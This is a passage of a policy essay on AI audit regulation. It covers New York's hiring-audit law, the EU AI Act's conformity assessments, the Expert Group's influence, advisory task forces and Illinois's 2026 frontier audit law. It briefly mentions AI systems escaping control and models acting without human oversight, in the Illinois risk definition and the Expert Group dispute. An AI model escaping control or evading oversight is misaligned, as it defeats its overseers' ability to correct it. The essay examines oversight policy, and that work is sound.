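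Outsiders can check only part of the auditors' work, because companies may remove confidential material from the published reports. Pinterest's report, for instance, was published with redactions. New York's reports are shorter and cover much less, but they consist largely of counts and rates, so Gerchick and colleagues could combine them and recalculate the uncertainty. That would be much harder to do with an auditor's written judgment on whether a platform had assessed its risks adequately.

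### Did the laws improve how people were treated?

| | New York City | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer, in the first instance | The European Commission |
| What the auditor must produce | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | An opinion on compliance with the Act |
| Standard for a good result | None | The Act's legal obligations |
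| Duty after a poor result | Publish it | Act on the auditor's recommendations |

The laws' designs explain much of the difference in their results. New York let employers decide whether the law covered them and gave those with poor results a reason to stay silent, so it got few audits and cannot tell how many are missing. The EU named the companies in advance, so a missing audit would be obvious. The weaker part of the EU law is its standard, because "assess and reduce systemic risks" leaves far more to the auditor's judgment than an impact ratio does.

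Neither record shows that people were treated better. In New York, the simplest check would be whether impact ratios rose from one year to the next. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare the 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024, but some reports reused data from the same period, others added newer records, and many did not identify the version of the tool. A higher ratio could therefore reflect a fairer tool, different applicants or a more favorable choice of data.

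The law was also meant to help applicants avoid biased tools, but it has probably helped few of them. The students who failed to find a report had clicked through an average of 19 pages. Even applicants who find one have no general right to have a person assess their application instead, so their only way to avoid the tool may be not to apply.

The law had some smaller effects. Auditors reported that it had led some clients to document their systems and discuss responsible use of AI for the first time. It also led one employer to stop using automated tools for its New York jobs. Whether that employer's applicants gained depends on how fairly its recruiters treat them, and the law does not require anyone to audit recruiters.

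Under the DSA, even a positive audit opinion would show only that a platform had met its legal obligations. Researchers would still have to measure whether, for example, teenagers saw fewer harmful videos afterwards, and whether the audit was the reason. The Gujarat researchers could answer the equivalent question because they had a randomly chosen comparison group. New York and the EU applied their requirements to every company in scope at once, so researchers there have no such group.

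## How did the EU's High-Level Expert Group shape audit requirements?

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment of every high-risk AI system before it goes on the market, and hiring tools count as high-risk. Some of the Act's requirements go back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people whom the European Commission appointed in June 2018 to give it non-binding advice on AI strategy. The Commission first asked for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. In 2019 it extended the group's mandate by a year, to July 2020, and the group added an assessment list and a paper on applying its recommendations in the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

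The group's work is easy to recognise in the Act's requirements for AI systems but much harder to find in the rules on who checks those systems.

### From the draft to the Ethics Guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for public comment on 18 December 2018. The draft sets out ten requirements for AI, including accountability. The passage on accountability concerns what happens after something has gone wrong, such as compensation, finding out who was at fault, or an explanation and an apology, and does not mention audits.

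The draft later lists auditability among its technical methods. The group explained that people can verify a system's algorithms, data and design if the system records its decisions and how it reached them. It thought that reviews by internal and external auditors could help lay people accept the technology, and that regulators would need new tools before they could audit AI. A preliminary checklist at the end of the draft includes the question "Is an (external) auditing of the AI system foreseen?", but no rule required developers to answer yes.

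The draft drew more than 500 comments. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, on 8 April 2019. It cut the requirements from ten to seven and made auditability part of accountability. The group wrote that AI systems in applications affecting fundamental rights, including safety-critical ones, "should be able to be independently audited". It also added certification to its list of methods and suggested that outside organisations could attest to the public that a system was transparent, accountable and fair.

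The sentence about independent audits calls for auditability but does not require anyone to carry out an audit. The developer of the supermarket's ranking tool could comply by logging the tool's scores, documenting the training data and being ready to show both to an auditor, even if no auditor ever came.

That would still be useful, since missing records hampered some of New York's audits. Auditors can act quickly on a complaint when a developer has kept good records for years, but an audit may be impossible without any records.

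The group also wrote that auditability did not necessarily require companies to make information about their business models and intellectual property openly available. It did not settle what a company must show an auditor in confidence, or who decides if the two disagree. Frontier developers and their evaluators were still arguing about both points in 2026.

### The recommendations and the assessment list

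The group's second document, published on 26 June 2019, contains 33 recommendations to EU institutions and national governments. The group advised policymakers to consider a mandatory "Trustworthy AI assessment" for systems that could significantly affect people's lives, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019).

This went further than the guidelines by raising the possibility of a legal duty, though policymakers were only to consider the idea. A duty to conduct an assessment also does not by itself require an outside assessor. The supermarket's developer could have met such a duty by filling in a form about its own product.

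Some of the group's own members wanted it to go further, including Fanny Hidvegi, who worked for the digital rights organisation Access Now and called for "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms". Access Now objected in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the recommendations put the fastest possible uptake of AI ahead of precautions. It did welcome the group's call for a ban on mass-scale scoring of citizens.

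Meanwhile, the group was testing the checklist from its guidelines. Between June and December 2019, more than 350 organisations tried it out and reported back through a survey, interviews or an online forum. Their main finding was that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements but, in many economic sectors, did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The organisations had volunteered, so their answers may not represent companies in general. The Commission could still use the finding to identify where new rules would add something.

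The final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI followed in July 2020, as a document and a prototype web tool. It includes a question on whether independent third parties can audit the system. In the 2019 version, the equivalent question had applied only to applications affecting fundamental rights. In both versions, companies assessed themselves. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) notes that the list was not mandatory, that organisations could add or ignore items, and that it had no certification scheme. Completing the list conscientiously might reveal a problem, but customers could not tell a company that had done so from one that had quickly ticked every box.

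### The White Paper's plan for outside assessment

The European Commission made the strongest proposal for independent audits. Its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020, proposed new legal requirements for high-risk AI and an "objective, prior conformity assessment" to verify that developers had met them.

The Commission proposed a two-part test for high risk. The system had to be used in a sector where serious risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and in a way that was itself risky. A hospital's appointment system, for example, would not normally qualify. Recruitment was an exception. The Commission wanted to treat it as high-risk in every sector, so a supermarket's tool for ranking job applicants would have been covered.

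Assessors could test or inspect a high-risk system before it went on sale, and check its algorithms and the data used to develop it. If the training data failed the requirements, the developer might have to retrain the system. Systems that keep learning during use might need repeated assessments. The Commission suggested that EU countries could entrust this work to notified bodies, and that testing centres "should enable the independent audit and assessment of AI-systems". It also acknowledged that some requirements, such as the duty to give users proper information, are not suited to a check before sale. Developers of lower-risk systems could apply for a voluntary quality label.

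Much of this plan came from existing product law, which required lifts, medical devices and many other products to undergo a conformity assessment before sale, often by an outside organisation called a notified body. The Commission wanted AI assessments to be part of these mechanisms wherever possible. It cited a 2008 decision that set out the standard procedures, ten years before the EU had an expert group on AI.

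Two philosophers on the Expert Group, Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, criticised the White Paper two months later. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, they complained that the Commission had drafted the White Paper without direct input from the group, had not waited for the group's final results, and had left members to read about it in the press. They asked why the group had worked for a year and a half if the Commission was going to ignore most of its detailed proposals.

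Yet they also called the prior conformity assessments the strongest proposal in the White Paper. They objected that the Commission had limited these assessments to high-risk sectors, so a product could escape scrutiny and then prove harmful in an unexpected use. It is hard to credit the group with the proposal for outside assessment when the members who felt ignored considered it the best part of a document they had not helped to write.

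The complaint that the European Commission had ignored the expert group was only partly justified. The Commission said it had taken the group's guidelines into account in its list of requirements, and it cited the results of the checklist trial. But it dropped many of the group's specific policy ideas, including a proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics.

### The consultation

When the Commission asked the public to comment on the White Paper, researchers at Cambridge, Valencia and Copenhagen gave one of the most detailed defences of outside assessment. In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) urged the Commission to keep assessment by independent testing centres and "not water it down".

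Belfield and colleagues gave three reasons why self-assessment would not be enough. Small companies would be at a disadvantage if each had to build its own assessment system. Developers are often not experts in the risks their products create, so it would be better to build that expertise in dedicated centres. Companies had also failed at self-assessment before, and the examples given were Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon.

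The point about expertise is the most persuasive, because a testing centre that examines 50 hiring tools will learn things no single developer can. Volkswagen's cars detected official emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, so an independent tester using the same predictable procedure would have been fooled too. The case supports outside assessment only if the assessors choose tests the company cannot anticipate.

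Belfield and colleagues also wanted testing centres to advise companies before, during and after an assessment. This would help small firms, but it would create a conflict between advising and auditing, which auditors in New York later disagreed about.

Many in industry took the opposing view that existing law was sufficient, and the White Paper offers some support for this. EU law on discrimination, data protection, consumer rights and product safety applies whether or not a company uses AI. For example, an employer that uses a ranking tool to reject women because of their sex already breaks the law. A second set of rules could add cost without adding protection.

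However, a ban on discrimination helps only if someone can discover the discrimination, and existing law was better at defining what companies may do than at helping anyone detect violations. The Commission argued that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard for people to prove that they have been harmed and for authorities to check whether a company has complied. It also identified gaps in product law. Outside certain sectors, it was unclear whether software sold on its own counted as a product. The rules also focused on risks present at the time of sale, although later updates can change how a system behaves.

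The European Commission reported in 2021 that a large majority of those consulted saw gaps in the law or a need for new legislation, while several warned against duplication and overregulation. The Commission had enough support to go ahead with a law, although people who answer a consultation are not a representative sample.

### Who checks what under the AI Act

The Commission dropped most of the outside assessment suggested in the White Paper from its proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021. Developers of hiring tools and most other listed high-risk systems would check their own products. The main exception was for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. In its explanation of the proposal, the Commission argued that self-checks, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, were reasonable because AI was changing quickly and "expertise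 for auditing is only now being accumulated".

The final Act of 2024 has the same basic structure. *Chapter III*, an edition by the law firm Hannes Snellman, collects the articles and recitals on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because the Act lists its use. The table shows who assesses such systems.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
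|---|---|
| A regulated product, or a safety component of one, such as software in a medical device | Normally a notified body, under the law for that product |
| Listed biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, welfare, policing, migration and the courts | The developer |

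Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows official standards. For a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

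In a self-check, the developer verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. No outsider has to see the evidence beforehand, so the CE mark on a hiring tool is not proof of an independent audit.

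A notified body examines the documentation and the quality system and has full access to the training and test data. It must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the developer's. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking, and subject to trade secret law. The Act therefore gives notified bodies outside-the-box access from the start and white-box access as a last resort. Certificates last for up to five years for regulated products and up to four for the listed uses, and the developer needs a new assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

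Notified bodies are independent in that they must not have a stake in the developer or its competitors, but the developer usually chooses and pays them. National authorities supervise notified bodies and can withdraw their status, though a similar threat did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest under the old system.

In its guidelines, the Expert Group singled out applications that affect fundamental rights as needing to be open to independent audit. Under the AI Act, however, the systems that most often go to an outside assessor are those built into physical products. Developers themselves assess most of the systems that affect people's access to jobs, benefits and courts.

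### Why the Act limits outside assessment

In recital 125 of the Act's introductory text, lawmakers acknowledged that outside assessment of high-risk systems is important. But they thought it appropriate to limit such assessment for AI uses such as hiring, "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety and these uses pose different kinds of risk.

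The concern about capacity was legitimate. An engineer who can certify a lift may not know how to calculate an impact ratio or recognise misleading training data, and a rushed requirement might have produced superficial certificates. The argument was weaker for hiring tools by 2024, because specialist firms had been auditing them for New York employers since 2023. Those audits varied in quality, but that is a reason to supervise auditors rather than rely on developers.

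The limit may also prolong the shortage it responds to, because notified bodies have little reason to hire specialists in discrimination if no developer of a hiring tool has to use their services. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-checks have worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Commission has no deadline for deciding, so the initial phase could last indefinitely.

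Self-checks also make enforcement more important. Developers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, and supervisory authorities can demand it. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask for documentation, and can request a test of the system if the documents don't show whether a breach has occurred. A rejected applicant could complain to such a body, which could start an examination of the ranking tool. This is close to what the Expert Group had asked for. The Act requires developers to build systems that can be audited, but for most of the listed uses it does not guarantee an audit.

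General-purpose models, such as the large language model the ranking tool may be built on, come under separate rules and a voluntary code of practice.

### The 2026 amendment

The requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that developers need were late.

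There was a good case for waiting for standards. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and without a standard each developer would decide what is appropriate. This matters most for self-checks, where no outside assessor can question the developer's interpretation. If the criteria are vague, a carefully tested hiring tool and a poorly tested one could both receive the CE mark.

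The delay also gives developers more time to put high-risk systems on the market before the rules apply. Those systems are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply eventually. Belfield and colleagues had advised the Commission not to exempt systems already in use, because a risky system does not become safer with age, but lawmakers exempted them. Many hiring tools may lose the exemption because they change often, but this gives developers a reason to argue that each change was minor.

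Nobody can yet compare the results of self-checks with those of notified bodies under the Act. Useful evidence from the listed uses is unlikely before 2028.

### How much was due to the group?

The evidence that the Expert Group influenced the requirements is strong. Recital 7 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU UK AI Navigator*, lists the group's guidelines among the texts that the rules for high-risk systems should take into account. A later recital lists all seven of the group's requirements. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission stated that it had derived its minimum requirements from the guidelines. The wording also matches closely, as the table shows.

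| Expert Group, 2019 | White Paper, 2020 | AI Act, 2024, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data that protects privacy | Data governance |
| Transparency | Information for deployers; records | Instructions for deployers; automatic logs |
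| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative training data | Checks of the data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No equivalent requirement | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Records; prior conformity assessment | Documentation; quality management; conformity assessment |

The Act narrowed some of the group's ideas. Fairness became mainly a duty to examine data for possible biases and take measures against them. The Act sets no impact ratio or limit on differences in error rates, so the supermarket's developer would have to choose its own measure. Societal and environmental well-being, which is hard to test in a single product, did not become a binding requirement.

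The similarity between the group's guidelines and the EU's later requirements does not prove that the group was the cause. Many organisations had published similar principles by 2019, and the group itself drew on existing human rights law. The European Commission's White Paper on AI also refers to Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which had called for five risk-based levels of regulation, and to Malta's voluntary certification system for AI. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) treats the group's guidelines as one of several initiatives behind the proposed AI Act. The Commission describes the group's work as "central" to its approach to AI, but it appointed the group and has an interest in showing that it took the group's advice.

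The checklist trial is better evidence that the group made a distinct contribution. It found that the law had gaps on traceability and human oversight. The White Paper cited that finding, and both subjects then appeared in the Commission's proposed requirements and in the Act. Human oversight was not a standard part of product law that the Act would have included anyway.

The evidence suggests that the group had little influence on the audit procedure. Notified bodies, declarations of conformity and the CE mark all came from product law, and the Commission proposed them for AI without waiting for the group to finish. The group's assessment list was a self-assessment, as most conformity assessments under the Act will be, but this is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission and the lawmakers justified relying on self-assessment by the shortage of qualified assessors and did not cite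 the list. Without the group, the EU would probably still have required conformity assessments for high-risk AI, though developers might have had to keep fewer logs and show less about human oversight.

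## Do expert advisory groups make for better audit rules?

The Expert Group could only advise, and the Commission adopted far more of its advice on what AI systems should be like than on who should check them. Two American groups worked on similar questions. New York City set up a task force in 2018 to advise on the software its own agencies use, and in 2024 California's governor asked three scholars for a report on governing advanced AI. Three groups is a small sample, and they differed in many ways, but their records allow a rough test of the arguments for and against such groups.

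### The arguments

Legislators often write rules for technology they do not understand. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) describes how James Vacca, a New York City council member, proposed in 2017 that city agencies publish the source code of their decision-making software, partly because he could not answer residents' questions about its results. An expert could have told him that source code reveals little about a machine-learning model without the training data, or that a law against biased software has to specify a measure of bias.

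A mixed group may also find wording that companies and civil society both accept, which makes a rule easier to pass. And it can publish guidance for companies to try out before any rules become binding. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, a member of the Expert Group and director of the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, defended the group on these grounds in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). She praised its diversity and its work to find consensus, and argued that only real-life trials could "avoid unforeseen consequences of policy making". The trial of the group's checklist supports her point about trials, since it helped the Commission find gaps in existing law.

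One objection is that members may have a stake in the rules. Developers gain from lenient audits, and people who sell audits gain when the law requires them. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher on the Expert Group, said in late 2020 that he was talking to major companies that hoped to "make a lot of money" from auditing AI, according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022).

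Consensus can also remove firm commitments, because a member who threatens to leave can hold up the whole text. And a government can put off a decision by appointing a group, then cite the group's advice without following it. In slides for a European Parliament seminar in March 2019, Thomas Metzinger, another philosopher on the Expert Group, called this "ethics-washing", which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

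### Who was on the Expert Group

In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 23 representatives of companies such as Google, IBM, Nokia and Airbus among the 52 members, or 26 with industry associations included. Only four members were experts in ethics. Metzinger's slides list 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. These add up to 52, so the slides probably count industry associations as civil society. EUobserver counts 56 members, perhaps because some joined later, with 26 from business and only six from civil society organisations. Business had about half the seats in both counts that include industry associations.

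The Commission originally planned to include more experts from civil society and fewer from companies, according to internal documents that EUobserver obtained. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only when one of its member unions gave up its own. When asked about the group's make-up, a Commission spokesperson pointed to the members' broad expertise and diverse views.

Counting members by employer misses other ties to industry. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with funding links to large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's research lab, and Andrea Renda held a chair at the College of Europe that Google paid for. Floridi and Renda both denied that the money had influenced their advice. Access Now, which had a seat and often criticised the industry's role, also receives money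 from technology companies.

Members appointed in a personal capacity were supposed to have no conflicts of interest. The Commission refused to release their declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check whether it had applied its own rule. A funding tie does not prove that a member changed position because of it.

The group's expertise was also uneven. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, found it remarkable that the group had no academic specialist in data protection. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, the legal scholar Veale (2020) criticised the group's second document for its framing, for weaknesses in representation and expertise, and for neglecting power and infrastructure in the digital economy.

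How an advisory group frames a problem can affect the audit rules it recommends. A group that starts by asking how to make a ranking tool trustworthy will probably recommend tests and records. It is less likely to ask whether employers should rank applicants by software, or who controls the job platforms whose data an auditor needs. Readers can check Veale's criticism against the group's text, but they cannot conclude from that criticism that different members would have written a better text.

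Access Now thought the group had put the uptake of AI ahead of precautions, and asked the EU to work with a much more diverse set of people. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized the group from the other side. In *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, Chivot (2019) complained that the group had missed a chance to propose reforms to data protection law. Criticism from both sides does not prove that the group was balanced, since one side could be right.

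### How "red lines" left the text

The group assigned Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define red lines, or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and came up with several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated face recognition and AI systems that hide what they are. The published guidelines don't use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable" and list "critical concerns" instead.

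The final wording is public, but the explanation for the change comes from members who opposed it. Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had told him to remove every reference to non-negotiable uses, and that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the references stayed. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them and did not respond to EUobserver.

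The two accounts are consistent, and Metzinger had complained at the Parliament about the missing red lines before the guidelines came out, so he did not invent the story afterward to explain a disappointing result. But both witnesses were on the losing side, and neither article cites minutes of the discussion. It is reasonable to believe that industry members pushed for the deletion, but it is less certain who made which threat.

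Bergmann worked for a company and helped draft the red lines, so this was not simply a dispute between industry and everyone else. Two academics, Floridi and Virginia Dignum, also threatened to withdraw, in their case over a section on long-term risks such as AI systems that develop consciousness or escape control. The group cut that section to a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. That was a better compromise than deleting the subject, because legislators could at least see that the experts disagreed.

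In a commentary that appears as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject. Two months later, the group took up some of what the compromise had left out, calling for a ban on mass-scale scoring of citizens and for specific criteria for red lines. The AI Act now prohibits several uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring.

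### Did industry weaken the audit rules?

The red lines concerned bans, so we can learn little about audits from their removal. The guidelines became firmer on audits between the draft and the final version, which added that some systems should be open to independent audit. The industry members did not block that sentence, possibly because it did not require any company to be audited.

In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accuses technology companies of lobbying for self-assessment of high-risk systems and using the Expert Group to gain influence. The Act did end up relying mostly on self-assessment, but if lobbying caused this, the timing suggests that companies probably lobbied the Commission directly rather than through the group. The Commission proposed outside assessment in February 2020, after the group had published its two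 main documents, and dropped most of it in April 2021, nine months after the group's mandate ended.

Industry had a clearer role in the group's assessment list. Bonefeld-Dahl, a lobbyist for technology companies, co-led the design of this checklist, which companies would fill in about themselves. This does not prove that the checklist was lenient, but people who had to rely on the answers had reason to want someone else in charge.

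She and Pachl also shared responsibility for drafting the recommendations on regulation, in which the group advised policymakers to *consider* a mandatory assessment. Pachl later called these recommendations "rather watered-down". Supporters of mixed groups could still count it as a success that a consumer advocate and an industry lobbyist had agreed on a text.

The same dispute has since moved to the bodies that write the detailed criteria. Under the AI Act, a developer checking its own hiring tool will rely heavily on technical standards. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) reports Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that 55% of the 143 members of the European committee on AI standards represented companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts civil society's share at 9%. Companies hold much of the necessary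 technical knowledge, which helps to explain their large share but is a weaker excuse for civil society's small one, because governments could pay other experts to take part.

Campaigners made similar complaints about the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that 13 experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, with more than 1,000 participants, but that campaigners accused the Commission of giving large companies privileged access. That the access was "privileged" is the campaigners' judgment, which is harder to check than a count of committee seats.

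### New York City's task force

Vacca's bill would have made agencies publish their source code and let the public test the software. City officials objected that this could make their systems less secure and help people game them. A later draft instead required a public list of the systems and their purposes, a plan for releasing technical information about them (or reasons for withholding it), and a task force to make recommendations. In December 2017 the council removed every disclosure requirement, kept only the task force, and passed the bill 47 to 0.

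The law gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six subjects, including how the city could determine whether a system disproportionately affected people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. The law did not require the city to follow the recommendations, and it protected several kinds of confidential information from disclosure.

The most obvious conflict of interest on New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force was the city government's. The task force's final report (2019) names three chairs and 17 members. All three chairs and six of the members were city officials, some from the police and education departments, whose software the group was meant to consider. Most of the other 11 members were academics, lawyers and advocates.

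In April 2019, almost a year after the mayor appointed the group, its chairs told the city council that the city did not plan to give the group a list of the systems in use. The members had not yet reviewed any systems, although some had asked repeatedly, and they had not agreed on what counted as an automated decision system. They eventually saw four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

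The city had some reason to be cautious. The law's definition was so broad that it could cover a spreadsheet that adds up a column, and some systems involved private or commercially confidential data. A complete list would therefore have been hard to compile, but that doesn't explain why the members waited so long for one example. Richardson worked at the AI Now Institute, whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker was on the task force, and wrote with critics of the city. But the task force's own report confirms that members disagreed about whether they needed to see real systems, and that they saw only four.

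The task force recommended that agencies assess their most important systems internally, looking for differences in outcomes and errors between groups of people. Agencies could choose to bring in outside experts for parts of this work. Some members wanted a central office with enforcement powers, but others objected, and the task force left those powers out of its report. It acknowledged that reaching consensus sometimes meant "adopting more generalized recommendations". Some members also thought that detailed advice would suggest more certainty than they had. They were probably right, but better access to the city's systems might have reduced their uncertainty.

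When the mayor released the report in November 2019, he also created the post of algorithms management and policy officer, StateScoop reported. This partly met the group's main request, a central body to guide agencies. But the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) pointed out that the officer had no budget yet and no guarantee of getting a full list of systems. PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) reported that some former members wished they had accomplished more. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* covered the city's defence against one member's public criticism.

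A week after the report's release, a council member introduced a bill to make the city report every year on the systems its agencies used. Two years earlier, the council had considered disclosure but chosen a task force instead. The city's later law on hiring audits is not evidence that the task force succeeded, because it covers employers' tools and the task force had no mandate to consider the private sector.

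### California's working group

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. He then convened a working group to advise him on guardrails for generative AI, according to Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its leaders were Li Fei-Fei of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group decided not to argue for or against any particular bill.

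*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 contributors, nearly all from those three institutions, including Deborah Raji and Sarah Cen, who had both published research on AI audits. Companies and campaign groups had no seats, so they could not block a recommendation by threatening to leave. But people with university posts can still have commercial ties, as the Expert Group showed, and a list of employers does not disclose financial interests.

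The group had no power to demand information from companies. It relied on published research, the companies' own safety reports and the history of other industries, including tobacco and energy, where companies had withheld or misrepresented evidence of harm. It also treated gaps in AI developers' disclosures as evidence. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 15% for transparency about how people used their models and what effects this had.

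In March 2025 the group published a draft, which drew more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version, published in June, summarises the main objections, such as the lack of standards for outside evaluators, and explains what the group changed. Outsiders could therefore influence the text without being able to veto it, and readers could see where those outsiders disagreed.

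Bommasani and colleagues call third-party assessment essential because developers alone cannot understand all the risks of their models. Outsiders are more numerous and varied, and can be free of commercial ties to the developer. The report supports a legal safe harbour for researchers who test models in the public interest. It also calls for companies to disclose how much time and access outside testers had, whether the company paid them, and whether it restricted what they could publish.

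The most useful lesson for a legislator comes from Wright's study of New York's hiring law, which Bommasani and colleagues cite to warn that a rule may fail if each company decides for itself whether the rule applies. Experts can supply this kind of detail, which a legislator might easily miss. But the report does not settle which developers should be audited, how often, or against which criteria.

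In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which protects whistleblowers and requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The working group had covered all three subjects. The law did not require independent audits or create a safe harbour for researchers, so the state used the group's advice on disclosure more than its advice on outside checks.

According to a website about CalCompute, a public computing project in the same law, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy informed the law's final provisions, including CalCompute's structure. The claim about CalCompute is doubtful because the report's working group treated public computing resources as outside its scope. The overlap between the report and the law on disclosure is better evidence of influence, although legislators could have taken those ideas from SB 1047 or the companies'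 own voluntary commitments.

### What went with advice that governments used

| | Expert Group | New York task force | California working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 52, about half from business | 20, nine of them city officials | 23, nearly all from two universities and a think tank |
| Interests | Commission withheld the declarations | Employers listed | Employers listed |
| Power to obtain information | None | None | None |
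| Government's duty to respond | None | Only to publish the report | None |
| Advice on independent audits | Some systems should allow them | Optional help from outside experts | Third-party assessment is essential |
| What the government adopted | Most of the requirements for high-risk systems | A central officer | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection |

None of the three groups could demand information, and no government had to answer their advice, so the comparison cannot show whether either requirement would help. It also does not clearly support public disclosure of interests, since the Commission adopted a good deal from the group whose declarations it kept secret.

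The governments' own plans fit the results better. The EU and California were considering rules for companies, and both adopted much of the advice they received on records and disclosure. New York's task force was advising the city to open its own agencies to scrutiny, and the city controlled both the task force's access to evidence and the response to its advice.

The case for a power to obtain information is still strong, because the New York members could hardly recommend how to audit systems they had not seen. A law could name the records that agencies must supply and let members read the sensitive ones in confidence. A duty to respond might have helped in Brussels, where two members complained that the Commission was ignoring most of the group's detailed proposals. The Commission said it left two of the seven principles out of its 2021 proposal because they were too vague for a legal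 act, EUobserver reported. A duty to respond could have made it explain the other omissions too. Such a duty would not force a government to accept advice, but a public refusal with reasons is easier to challenge than silence. Published declarations of interests would help readers judge the advice, whether or not the government used it.

These powers would not settle who has to be audited. Experts can tell legislators what records an auditor needs and which loopholes have ruined earlier laws. But requiring a developer to pay for an audit is also a decision about who bears the cost, and an advisory group that needs the developer's agreement is poorly suited to make that decision.

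## Should the law require audits of AI developers now?

Three US states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, but only Illinois required some developers to pay for an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July. The act made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

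### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, if that is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

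The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act that deals with catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

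Developers covered by this part must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, they must explain how they set danger thresholds, decide whether their safeguards are adequate, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of models they use only internally. They must also publish a report on each new model and send the state regular summaries of their internal risk assessments. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

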